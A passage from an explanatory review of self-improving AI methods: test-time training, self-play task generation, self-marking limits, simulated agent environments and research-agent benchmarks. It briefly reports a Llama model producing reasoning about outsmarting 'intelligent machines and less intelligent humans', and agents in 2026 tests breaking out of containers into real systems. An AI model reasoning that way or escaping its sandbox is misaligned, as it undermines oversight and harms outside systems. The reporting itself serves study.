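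| Training, with every attempt starting from scratch | 5,274 |
| 25,600 plain samples | 5,352 |

(The 1,203 comes from the team's own timing, and the 1,161 in the previous table from the contest's.)

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference, cutting the GPU program's running time from 5,352 to 2,061 microseconds without any training. The gain was much larger than Gideoni and colleagues found in mathematics. A fast GPU program probably needs many improvements in sequence, whereas a model can often write a good optimisation procedure for a mathematical bound in one attempt.

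Training without reuse achieved almost nothing. Training combined with reuse cut the time by a further 40% when it favoured the best attempts, but barely helped when it used the average. AlphaGo Zero depends on a similar combination of search and learning. The evidence for the combination here comes from one run of each version on one task, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

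The exact rule for choosing starting solutions mattered less. The simpler version nearly always continued from the best solution so far and still beat the best human entry. In early experiments on other tasks, however, too little exploration was a bigger problem.

TTT-Discover works only on problems with a graded score. If only a complete solution earns a reward, every attempt at a hard problem may score 0, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. AlphaProof addressed this by training on easier variants of the problem, but TTT-Discover has no way to generate them.

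TTT-Discover also trains its model on one problem at a time, starting each from the original weights. The aim is to solve the current problem, even if the model gets worse at everything else. This puts the method between AlphaEvolve, which doesn't train its model, and AlphaGo Zero, whose network improved over millions of different games.

### Training only a guide

Training a model with 120 billion weights for a single problem is expensive, and the score doesn't show whether an attempt failed because of a bad idea or a bug. *Evolving in Thought Space* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, October 2026) divides the work between two models. A small guide model with 8 or 14 billion weights reads a summary of an earlier solution and suggests, in ordinary language, how to change that solution. A much stronger model, GLM-5.2, writes the code. Training changes only the guide, using TTT-Discover's objective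 and its rule for choosing starting solutions.

The table compares versions with an 8-billion-weight model on TriMul and on packing irregular pieces as tightly as possible, scored out of 100.

| Version | Packing score | TriMul, microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Trained guide, GLM-5.2 writes the code | 91.89 | 1,226 |
| Untrained guide, GLM-5.2 writes the code | 84.85 | 1,257 |
| Small model trained to write the whole solution | 41.63 | 9,665 |

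Training the guide helped considerably with packing, but it made the TriMul program only about 2.5% faster. Most of the performance on both tasks came from GLM-5.2. With a 14-billion-parameter guide, the TriMul time fell to 1,129 microseconds. TTT-Discover's program took 1,262 microseconds on the same set-up. That is about 100 microseconds more than its original timing, so small differences between published times mean little. By August 2026, an entry on the contest's public leaderboard had reached 1,128 microseconds.

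A fairer comparison with TTT-Discover uses gpt-oss-120b to write the code in both cases. On the packing task, the guided version scored 83.19 and cost about $120, while TTT-Discover scored 83.72 and cost about $283. The saving came from reaching a similar score in fewer attempts, 3,840 compared with 25,600, because each attempt by the guided version cost more, about three cents instead of one. Jiang and colleagues attribute the saving to not training the large model. The comparison doesn't show whether TTT-Discover would have done as well if it had stopped equally early.

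## Can a language model set its own problems and mark its own answers?

AlphaEvolve and TTT-Discover work on problems that people chose, using scoring programs that people wrote. Self-play gave AlphaGo Zero new positions of about the right difficulty, and since 2025 researchers have tried to generate tasks for language models in a similar way. One copy of a model, the *proposer*, writes tasks, and another, the *solver*, attempts them. Both learn by reinforcement. This works fairly well when something outside the model can mark the answers, but when the model marks its own, improvement has usually stopped after a few rounds.

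### Rewarding the right difficulty

If the proposer earned more whenever the solver failed, it would learn to write impossible tasks. If it earned more whenever the solver succeeded, it would write trivial ones. A common compromise is

reward = 1 − |2p − 1|

where p is the share of attempts that the solver gets right. At p = 0.5 the reward is 1 − 0 = 1, at p = 0.9 it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and at p = 0 it is 1 − 1 = 0. Half is also the solve rate at which RLVR wastes the fewest attempts.

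Some systems instead use 1 − p, with no reward if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

| Correct attempts out of 10 | Reward that peaks at half | Reward for rare success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The second rule gives the proposer a higher reward the more often the solver fails, but no reward if every attempt fails, as often happens on tasks the solver almost never gets right. With five attempts per task, the proposer's average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)^5, which is highest when p, the solver's chance of success on each attempt, is about a third. The two rules therefore favour more similar tasks than the table suggests.

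### Three kinds of judge

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to both set problems and solve them, and uses Python to check the answers. As proposer, the model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. As solver, the model has to predict the output, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits some examples. In the last case, Python tests the program on examples that the solver hasn't seen. The system also runs each proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. The task collection started with one program, which returned its input. The model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, so the paper's phrase "zero data" describes only this later stage of training.

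In SPIRAL, also from 2025, one model plays both sides of noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a negotiation game, and the rules determine the winner. When the researchers trained it against a fixed opponent instead, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5% but levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited that opponent. In self-play, it won about half its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training.

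*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses no outside judge. It starts with two copies of a model, a proposer that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers them, and trains them in turn. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. The p in the proposer's reward therefore measures how often the solver agrees with itself, which may differ from how often it is right. The solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match the label.

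| System | Judge | Starting model | Average score before and after | How long improvement lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 → 50.4 (code and mathematics) | Beyond 200 steps, though a 3B model levelled off |
| SPIRAL | Game rules | Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 → 44.5 (eight reasoning tests) | The run lasted 400 steps |
| R-Zero | Majority vote | Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 → 49.9 (seven mathematics tests) | Three rounds, then a sharp drop |

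The systems were evaluated on different tests, so their gains can't be used to rank them. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) reports improving a 3B (3-billion-weight) Llama model with a simpler game, in which one model both proposes and solves problems, and the proposer is trained to lower the solver's reward. That reward can come from checking correctness or measuring preference, so the method needs no outside problems but may still need an outside judge.

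Absolute Zero's 7B coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Learning to propose tasks accounted for little of its success, though. In a test with another 7B model, the score was 46.8 with full training and 45.4 when only the solver was trained. The proposer was normally shown examples of earlier tasks so that it would propose different ones, and without them the score was 43.8. Variety seems to have mattered more than setting tasks at exactly the right difficulty. In R-Zero, by contrast, training the proposer produced about two thirds of the gain.

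SPIRAL's result is harder to interpret. Training on poker alone raised the 4B model's score to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games together did. A model seems unlikely to learn that much mathematics and science from one small card game. The base model may have learned mainly to reason at length and finish with a clear answer, as may the model that Molfetta and colleagues trained on board games. A 7B model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions gained only 1.4 points from SPIRAL.

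### The limit on self-marking

Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 40% of the time. Another 30% of its answers contain mistakes that it can detect on rereading, and the last 30% contain mistakes that it can't. If it discards the answers in which it detects mistakes, 40 of the remaining 70 are correct, and training on those 70 can raise its accuracy to about 57%. A second round then adds nothing, because the model can't detect any of the mistakes that are left.

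Song and colleagues formalised this limit in 2024 as the *generation–verification gap*. This gap is the average quality of a model's answers after the model filters or weights them by its own judgement, minus their average quality before. In the example, the gap is 17 percentage points in the first round and zero in the second. Song and colleagues found that one version of the gap grows with pretraining compute, so larger models have more to gain from marking their own work.

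The gap between solving a problem and checking the answer also depends on the task. Substituting a proposed solution into an equation is easier than solving the equation, so a model can catch many of its own algebra mistakes. But if it misremembers a date, it can't correct the error by consulting the same memory.

In another 2024 paper, Audrey Huang and colleagues described self-improvement as sharpening. They start from the premise that models are often better at recognising a good answer than at writing one. Self-training teaches the model to immediately give the answer it would have picked after writing and comparing many, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its search. But AlphaGo Zero also kept receiving new information from the results of finished games, while a model that only marks its own answers receives no new information.

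### How a vote can reinforce a mistake

Majority voting works when wrong answers are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 10% of the time, a large enough vote picks the right one, even though most attempts fail. Voting can fail when the model tends to repeat the same mistake.

In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10p, but the correct answer is 5p. If a small model answers 10p in 7 of 16 attempts, 5p in 5 and something else in 4, the vote makes 10p the label. RLVR then gives each 10p answer an advantage of +1.13 and each 5p answer −0.88. Training therefore makes the mistake more common and the correct answer rarer, so 10p is even more likely to win the next vote.

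R-Zero's filter would keep this question, because the model would typically answer 10p in four or five of ten attempts, which is within the filter's range. R-Zero's training also encourages the proposer to write such questions, because the proposer's reward is highest when half the solver's answers agree. The answers can disagree because a question is usefully hard, but also because it is ambiguous or has no answer.

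### Why the gains fade

Huang and colleagues followed R-Zero for four rounds and compared it with a version that used one model for both roles. They used Google's Gemini to check the labels.

| Round | Two models: mathematics score | Two models: correct labels | One model: mathematics score | One model: correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71% | 47.3 | 63% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56% | 47.0 | 47% |
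| 3 | 49.1 | 49% | 45.6 | 33% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42% | 43.9 | 34% |

On a different sample, with GPT-4o as the checker, the share of correct labels fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the share also fell in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images, from an estimated 72% to 61% as VisPlay's proposer improved. Some decline is expected, because a better proposer writes harder questions and the solver's vote is less reliable on those.

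Huang and colleagues doubt that bad labels, the obvious explanation, are the main cause of R-Zero's collapse. The smallest model they tested, with 0.6 billion weights, peaked after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct. The model with 4 billion weights kept improving until the third round, when only 49% of its labels were correct. They suspect that training only on self-made data also reduces variety and amplifies the model's biases.

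*R-Diverse* argues that questions in systems like R-Zero look varied but collapse into a few recurring patterns. R-Zero penalises questions that resemble others in the same batch, and removing this penalty lowered its mathematics score from 49.1 to 45.8. But the penalty compares wording, and only within a batch, so the proposer can repeat a calculation in different words or return to an old type of question in a later batch.

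Not every system has declined after three rounds. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about images without outside data, reports that an 8B model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7% to 54.1% in three rounds. Average accuracy was still improving after two more rounds, though five rounds is a short run.

People also have less control over what a model learns when it sets its own tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model trained with Absolute Zero occasionally produced worrying reasoning, including a passage about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They concluded that such training still needs oversight, even if nobody has to write the problems.

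### Taking the answers from documents

One remedy is to give the proposer information that the solver lacks. *SPICE* (2025) does this with a large collection of documents. The proposer reads a document and writes a question about it, and the solver answers without seeing the document. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) explains that the source text provides the solver's training signal, so the label doesn't depend on a vote. The documents also contain facts the model didn't already know. SPICE outperformed self-play without documents on mathematics and general reasoning.

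Search agents, which look things up before answering, suit this approach. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), Yue, Upasani and colleagues trained a proposer and a solver that could both search Wikipedia. The proposer wrote questions that required one to four linked facts, along with their answers. It received the highest reward when exactly one of the solver's five attempts matched its own answer.

A 3B model trained this way gave the exact expected answer to 32.6% of questions on average across seven test sets. Search-R1, a comparable agent trained on questions and answers from people, scored 32.7%. The 7B version scored 37.2%, against 38.4% for Search-R1. R-Zero, which the researchers had adapted to use search, scored 25.6% with the 3B model.

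Dr. Zero replaced most of the human supervision with search results, but its gains came early. The 3B model scored 30.4%, 31.9% and 32.6% after its first three rounds, and the 7B model scored 36.6%, 37.2% and 36.0%. Further rounds brought little or no improvement, partly because errors in how the program handled text between searches sometimes made training unstable, especially for the 7B model.

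*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had an untrained 9B model write questions meant to require several documents, and used GLM-5 to judge 10,000 of them. GLM-5 judged that only 24% needed several documents, 47% mentioned several things but needed only one lookup, and 29% were invalid because they gave away the answer or lacked support in the documents. A reward based on the solve rate can't detect the single-lookup questions, because the solver may fail half the time on one difficult lookup.

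SearchMaster makes three changes:

- The proposer has to write down a chain of evidence that links several documents, then base its question on the whole chain.
- A task that the solver sometimes gets right earns 0.2 + 0.8 · min(h/10, 1), where h is the number of different searches in the shortest successful attempt. A task that needs two searches earns 0.36, and one that needs eight earns 0.84.
- Both roles lose reward if they open too many documents for each search they make.

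The second change was a new reward, which kept the shortest successful attempts at eight to ten searches during training. With a reward based on solve rate, they settled at two or three as the solver improved. The third change addressed the model's habit of opening documents instead of searching for new ones. In the worst attempts, 56% of the extra openings were of documents the model had already read.

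On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult web research, the 9B model scored 30.1% before training, 45.2% after ordinary self-play and 60.2% with all three changes. The changes added about as much as self-play did. Across six tests, the 9B model's average rose from 38.2% to 51.5%, and a 27B model's from 51.3% to 62.5%. Training used only 1,280 starting documents over 20 short iterations, so it is unclear whether a longer run would plateau as Dr. Zero did.

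SearchMaster uses a frozen copy of its starting language model as the judge. This is less risky than R-Zero's vote because the judge's task is easier. It checks a question against the documents the proposer found, and the solver's answer against the proposer's. Because it is frozen, the judge also can't adapt to the solver, but any consistent mistakes it makes will remain.

### Writing whole environments

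A proposer can also write complete environments for practice. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes them as Python programs. Each program sets up a situation, computes the result of each action and gives the reward. A simple one might choose a secret word and give feedback on each guess. The same model then learns to act in these environments, which may involve reasoning puzzles or using software tools over many steps.

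In SPADE, the proposer also writes a hint for each environment. SPADE rewards the proposer with the difference between the solver's average scores with and without the hint, instead of using the solve rate.

| Environment | Score with hint | Score without hint | Proposer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Within reach | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A large difference shows that the solver can succeed with the hint but hasn't yet learned to succeed without it, though there may be nothing to learn. For example, if the solver has to guess a random number and the hint reveals it, the proposer earns a high reward for a useless task. The proposer also writes the program that marks the answers, so the environments need checking too.

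With a 30B model, SPADE beat the strongest method that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Training on tool use raised the model's score by 5.7 points on one test and 13.9 on another. Liu and colleagues found it critical that the proposer draw on documents from a large collection and have a record of earlier environments. Even with code to run the tasks, a model that relied only on its own ideas did worse.

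### Starting from random weights

All the systems above begin with a model trained on human text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) instead trained two small models from random weights, each with fewer than 25 million weights. A generator writes programs in a minimal programming language, and a learner tries to predict each program's output one byte at a time. (A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and computers store text, images and sound as bytes.) The learner needs no judge, because running the program gives the correct next byte.

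The generator can't simply earn reward for output that is hard to predict. Random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be, and they teach nothing. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program when its output would push the learner's weights along the line in which they have been moving:

r = |g · P(θ(e/2) − θ(e))|

Here g is the direction in which the new output would change the learner's prediction error, and θ(e) is the learner's weights at round e. The bracket compares the weights halfway through training so far with the current ones, and P rescales each weight as the learner's training algorithm does. Output the learner has mastered earns little because g is near zero, and random output earns little because g points in an unrelated direction. Output earns the most when it extends something the learner has begun to learn.

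By round 512, the generator had produced programs that print the Fibonacci numbers. Choosing programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to do the same.

The researchers then tested the learner on text, images, music, speech and DNA that it had never trained on. They had used some natural data to choose settings such as the learning rate, but none to adjust the weights. For each kind of data, the prediction error L fell predictably with the amount of computation C:

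L = E + A · C^(−α)

E is the error that remains however much computation the method uses, and A and α are constants fitted to the results. If α were 0.1, for example, ten times as much computation would remove about a fifth of the error above E. The fitted values of α were similar to those for models trained directly on natural data. Training on random programs from the same language improved the learner much more slowly, so most of the benefit came from the generator's choices.

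The learner could also pick up new tasks from examples in its input. It became almost perfect at reversing strings, and after about eight examples it began to add numbers correctly. A different kind of artificial data, built from grammar-like rules, worked better for text and code but worse for images, music and speech.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between general patterns and facts about a particular world, both of which a model learns from data. Patterns such as repetition and nesting occur almost everywhere, and a model can practise predicting them on the output of programs. Self-play cannot reveal the name of a river or the behaviour of a particular piece of software, so a model has to get such facts from data or from interacting with the world. It is unknown whether the trend would continue in models thousands of times larger, or whether self-play would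 still help a model that had already learned the general patterns from human text.

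## What changes in long tasks that cannot be rewound or cheaply checked?

An agent that writes software, uses websites or runs experiments has to wait for each action to take effect, and often can't undo it. AlphaGo Zero ran the 1,600 simulations behind one move in 0.4 seconds. If each of an agent's actions took 30 seconds, trying 1,600 of them one after another to choose a single step would take more than 13 hours.

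If each step takes 30 seconds, one attempt at a 50-step task takes 25 minutes. AlphaGo Zero learned from 4.9 million games in its three-day run. Even without any search, the same number of attempts at this task would keep one machine busy for about 230 years. Running them in parallel on 10,000 machines would still take more than a week, and it wouldn't reduce the total machine time.

Agents face other obstacles besides time. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that some actions are irreversible, such as deleting an item on a real website, and that most environments have no reliable way to reset. Websites also change, so the same action can bring different feedback on different days. Results may also arrive late. For example, a flaw in a program's design may cause trouble only months later, when the agent has made thousands of other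 changes that could be the cause.

Some work can't be checked automatically, so a person has to read it to judge its quality. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated 512 answers in every training step. At ten minutes per answer, people would need about 85 hours to grade the answers from one step.

Researchers have tried copying the environment, predicting what it would do, learning more from each attempt, and choosing more carefully what to attempt.

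### Environments that can start again

A container is a packaged set of files and programs that starts in the same state every time. Developers can train a coding agent by putting a project with a known fault into a container and letting the agent edit files and run commands. Tests then decide the reward, and the next attempt begins with a fresh copy. This keeps two of the conditions that made Go suitable, a simulator that can restart and a score that takes little computation. To search from the middle of an attempt, a program also has to save the container's state at that point. Chen and colleagues note that containers and virtual machines are already costly to run in large batches.

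Their results suggest how much a resettable environment can help. WebShop is a simulated online shop in which agents can practise freely. WebArena-Lite has more realistic websites but no scalable way to reset them. Three small models that learned by imitating recorded examples succeeded on 32–35% of WebShop tasks, and reinforcement learning in the shop brought the same models to 62–66%. On WebArena-Lite, the success rates were 5.5–7.3% with imitation and 6.1–7.3% with reinforcement learning. Resetting probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the WebArena-Lite tasks are harder and more groups of attempts at them contain no success.

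SPADE had a language model write such environments, while *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) generates them from fixed rules, without people or language models. The rules create fictional worlds, so search agents can't already know the facts and have to learn to look them up. Practice in these worlds made agents better at real searches, though agents trained on a real copy of Wikipedia did better on questions about that copy.

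A container can hold a copy of a company's code but not its customers. Developers also have to seal it off from the outside. In several tests in 2026 they failed to, and their agents broke into real systems.

### Predicting what the environment would do

When nobody can copy an environment, a model can learn to imitate it, as MuZero did with the rules of board games. Chen and colleagues built a system called DreamGym, in which a language model with 8 billion weights plays the part of the website. It learned from recorded steps on real sites, each with a written explanation of why the action had its effect. During an agent's training, it repeats three steps:

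1. It reads the task, the attempt so far and some similar steps from its records.
2. It reasons about what the agent's latest action would do, then describes the resulting page as a short list of elements.
3. It gives a reward of 1 if the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise.

DreamGym also writes new tasks by varying those on which the agent's successes and failures are most evenly balanced, because the agent learns most from these under GRPO. Without new tasks, success on WebShop fell from 63.9% to 57.3%.

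The table gives the range across three models, all trained with GRPO. ALFWorld is a set of simulated household tasks.

| Where the agent trained | Real steps in training | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 62.1–66.1% | 65.3–79.8% | 6.1–7.3% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 59.3–68.3% | 62.1–71.0% | 9.1–13.3% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 70.5–75.0% | 65.0–82.4% | 9.7–13.9% |

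The count of zero excludes the recorded steps used to train the simulator. Between 2,000 and 10,000 of these were enough for competitive results. On WebShop, simulated practice followed by 5,000 real steps beat training on 80,000 real steps by 6 to 10 percentage points. With PPO, another training algorithm, one of the three models gained nothing from this approach.

The gains on WebArena-Lite are large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The best result with either algorithm was 14.5%, or 24 of 165 tasks. Chen and colleagues write that success rates there exceeded 30%. No success rate in their table is that high, but the figure does fit the relative improvement.

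MuZero's training games ended with a real result, whereas DreamGym's simulator also determines whether the agent succeeded. If it gets that wrong, training can reward a failed attempt or penalize a successful one. Errors also add up over a long task. If a simulator gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every step right in 60% of 10-step attempts but only 8% of 50-step attempts.

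*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a much larger attempt. Its simulators learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, phones and search engines. Another model scored their predictions against the real responses. The larger simulator averaged 58.7 out of 100, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored only 37.8 on search engines, whose results depend on a web that keeps changing.

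The Qwen team then used this simulator to train a smaller agent. In one experiment, the agent practised in 4,000 simulated environments modelled on everyday computer work. Its score on one test, Claw-Eval, rose from 65.4 to 69.7, compared with 66.7 when an ordinary language model did the simulating. Practice with software tools went less smoothly at first:

| Test of tool use | Before | After plain simulation | After guided simulation |
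|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

In guided simulation, the simulator received a description of the environment's hidden state, such as the contents of a database, and instructions on when to return errors or incomplete results. The descriptions came from tasks that stronger agents had solved in real environments, so the simulator added to real experience but still depended on it.

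For search, the team invented 1,000 fictional worlds, each with its own database. Training in these worlds with a simulated search engine raised the agent's score on WideSearch, a test of collecting facts from the web, from 34.0 to 50.3. Training with a live search engine raised it to 45.6. The team designed the simulated engine to leave complete answers out of its result snippets, so the agent learned to open more pages, 4.0 per attempt instead of 2.5. With the live engine, it learned to open only 1.5. The simulated engine seems to have produced the better score because it was harder to use than the live one, not because it was more accurate. The databases also supplied exact answers, so training didn't rely on the simulator to determine what was true.

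A simulator can also help an agent after training. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes WebDreamer, which uses a language model to predict the result of each candidate action before the agent acts on the real site. This is most useful when an action can't be undone, though the agent can still make a serious mistake if the prediction is wrong.

### Learning more from each attempt

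Long attempts make credit assignment harder. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares continuations of the same beginning, as tree search over reasoning does, but branches at whole agent steps, each made up of a thought, an action and the environment's response.

For each question, the agent first makes some complete attempts. The program then picks random steps from those attempts, and the agent continues again from each one. A continuation takes about half as much work as a full attempt on average, so two attempts with two extra branches each give six results for the work of four full attempts. Each attempt and its branches form a tree. The method compares each result with the average for its own tree and with the average for all the trees, then adds the two comparisons.

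Ji and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight model to answer questions that need several searches. The table shows the percentage of exact answers at each training budget, using the best tree shape they tried for that budget.

| Budget per question, in full attempts | Separate attempts | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

The tree's lead is largest at the smallest budget because training with separate attempts failed there. The untrained model already scored 15.8. At a budget of four, a tree with ordinary credit scored 33.8, so about two points of the five-point gain came from having more results and about three from crediting steps separately. Training collapsed when results were compared only within their own tree, because an average of three results is very noisy.

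A model with 14 billion weights gained 3.5 points. On BrowseComp, a hard test of web research, the larger model improved only from 2.4 to 2.6. Ji and colleagues blame a lack of hard enough training questions.

This kind of branching still requires the agent to return to an earlier state. It can always do this if it only searches, but not after it has sent an email. In environments with chance, the best of several branches may only have been lucky, so Lu and colleagues credit a step with the average of its branches instead of the best one.

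Researchers are still working out where to branch. Ji and colleagues chose branch points at random, but *TreeHCA* (2026) describes newer methods that use the model's uncertainty to choose them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey from June 2026, calls search inside the training loop "a largely open research area".

All of this assumes that something can mark the final answer. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, try to credit steps without that. Their agent answers a question several times, and a separate model groups the answers by meaning. Each group gets a weight q, which is higher if the group is larger and if the documents that the agent found support its answer. A turn in an attempt then earns

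r = q · [log p(after) − log p(before)]

where p is the probability that the agent's model gives to that attempt's answer, before and after the turn. Suppose the answer's group has a weight of 0.6. A search that raises the answer's probability from 10% to 40% earns 0.6 × log 4 = 0.83. If the next search lowers it to 30%, that search earns −0.17. The final turn also earns a share of q itself, so attempts that end in a well-supported answer do better overall.

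| Training method | Uses correct answers? | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method without correct answers | No | 35.3% | 37.7% |
| Self-Induced Outcome Potential | No | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary GRPO | Yes | 37.1% | 38.8% |

These are averages over seven sets of search questions. When Hu and colleagues kept the turn rewards but spread their total evenly over the whole attempt, the 4B model's score fell to 35.1%, so crediting individual turns seems to help a little. Like majority voting, the method can still give the most weight to a popular mistake if misleading documents support it. It also depends on short answers that a program can group by meaning, whereas ten designs for a building would probably form ten groups.

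### Searching over whole experiments

In machine-learning research, one trial may be a training run that lasts half an hour, so eight hours allow only 16 trials one after another. That is far too few for visit counts to be informative. In *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) instead try to learn as much as possible from each result.

In ARTS, every node of the search tree is a whole experiment, with a hypothesis, code, logs and a score. A reasoning model called the scientist reads the logs and chooses which experiment to build on. It proposes several hypotheses with a probability for each, and the program draws one at random to keep the search varied. A second model writes and runs the code. Most earlier methods choose the next node by its score, which can't show whether a poor result came from a bad idea or bad execution.

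One task was to classify brain activity from recordings, where lower scores are better. ARTS turned the recordings into images and scored 0.557. Two variations on this approach did worse, at 0.702 and 0.565. According to Juneja and colleagues, AIRA, a Monte Carlo tree search guided by scores, would treat these results as a sign that the approach was exhausted. AIRA did move on to other methods, which failed badly. The ARTS scientist found in the logs that both variations were still improving when training stopped, so it kept the approach and eventually reached 0.467.

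Juneja and colleagues compared four methods on 22 tasks. Each method had three runs per task, with eight hours and one graphics processor per run. The table shows average results on five of the tasks. MLEvolve is an evolutionary system, and linear search builds each experiment on the previous one.

| Task | Better if | Linear | AIRA | MLEvolve | ARTS | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain activity | lower | 0.543 | 0.550 | 0.583 | 0.499 | 0.272 |
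| Ink on ancient scrolls | higher | 0.479 | 0.309 | 0.549 | 0.551 | 0.831 |
| Old Japanese script | higher | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.921 | 0.843 | 0.950 |
| Language modelling | lower | 3.986 | 4.673 | 4.015 | 3.827 | 3.500 |
| Driving a car up a hill | higher | 45.4 | 80.8 | 84.8 | 95.7 | 99.0 |

ARTS had the best result on 16 of the 22 tasks, and its average score was 15.3% higher than the best rival's. It usually trailed for the first hour or two because it tried a wider range of ideas. By the researchers' own labels, 45% of its experiments started a new approach, compared with 3% of AIRA's.

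Some of this success may come from a stronger model rather than a better search. ARTS used OpenAI's o3 as the scientist, while the other methods apparently used Gemini 3 Flash, the cheaper coding model, for both jobs. When an untrained model with 4 billion weights replaced o3, ARTS fell behind MLEvolve on nine of the 12 tasks in that test.

The small model improved greatly when it could learn from its search. Juneja and colleagues used test-time training, giving the model a reward of 1 whenever its experiment scored in the top 30% so far. On a scale where 0 is the starting program and 1 is the best human result, its average rose from 0.72 to 1.01. One task, predicting who survived the sinking of the Titanic, inflates both averages. Every method beat the best human score on it by an implausible margin, perhaps because the passenger list is public. Without that task, the average calculated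 from the published scores still rose from 0.52 to 0.77. As with TTT-Discover, search and learning together worked better than search alone.

Prediction can also reduce the number of experiments needed. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), a language model reads records of past experiments and predicts how new proposals would turn out. The system runs only a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their results to the records, which improves later predictions.

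### How far agents have come

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. On eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same coding agent always did the programming. The study tested 20 models and 24 experts with the same budgets. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

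The tasks were easy to check, ran on a single processor, and used problems that somebody else had chosen. Progress came from small and moderate improvements, not new ideas. *rTaste* (2026) found a similar pattern when models read a recent paper and proposed small follow-up experiments. Most of the proposals were sound, but few offered a new research direction.

The Remote Labor Index covers a broader range of work. It tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported 2.5% for the best agent at the time. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

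Neither test shows which training method produced its scores. The developers may have used more human examples, larger base models, reinforcement learning in containers, learned simulators or better surrounding software.

### Does skill spread to work that no machine can check?

If training on automatically checkable tasks also makes agents better at other work, the shortage of automatic checks matters much less, because developers could train agents on code and mathematics and use them for everything else. The most striking evidence that it does is the rise in agents' scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the finished projects. Scores rose during a period when developers relied heavily on checkable tasks, but the developers may also have trained agents on freelance-style work with human or model judges.

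*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports a more controlled result. It trained one model only to predict how environments respond to single actions, without letting it act. The model then improved on all seven tests of acting as an agent, including three from fields missing from its training. On those three, its scores rose from 53.6 to 64.9, from 39.8 to 49.4 and from 62.3 to 71.3. The share of its predictions that were correct during real tasks also rose, from 69.9% to 78.3%, which may explain how the skill carried over. However, these tests have defined scores, so the experiment shows that the skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but not whether it carries over to tasks that can't be checked.

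Other results suggest that practice helps mainly on similar tasks. Agents that practised in DreamGym's version of WebShop also improved on WebArena-Lite, and vice versa, but their performance dropped sharply on household tasks. In *PhantomEnvironments*, practice with questions that compare two things helped specifically with real questions of that type.

The best evidence for scepticism comes from research proposals, which no program can mark. In August 2026, Anthropic described TASTE, a set of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments in which experienced researchers had judged which proposal was better. Other researchers would agree with these judgements an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is about five points, so the model was only about two standard deviations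 above chance. Anthropic models can run checkable experiments more efficiently than experts, but this one was weak at judging which experiments were worth running.

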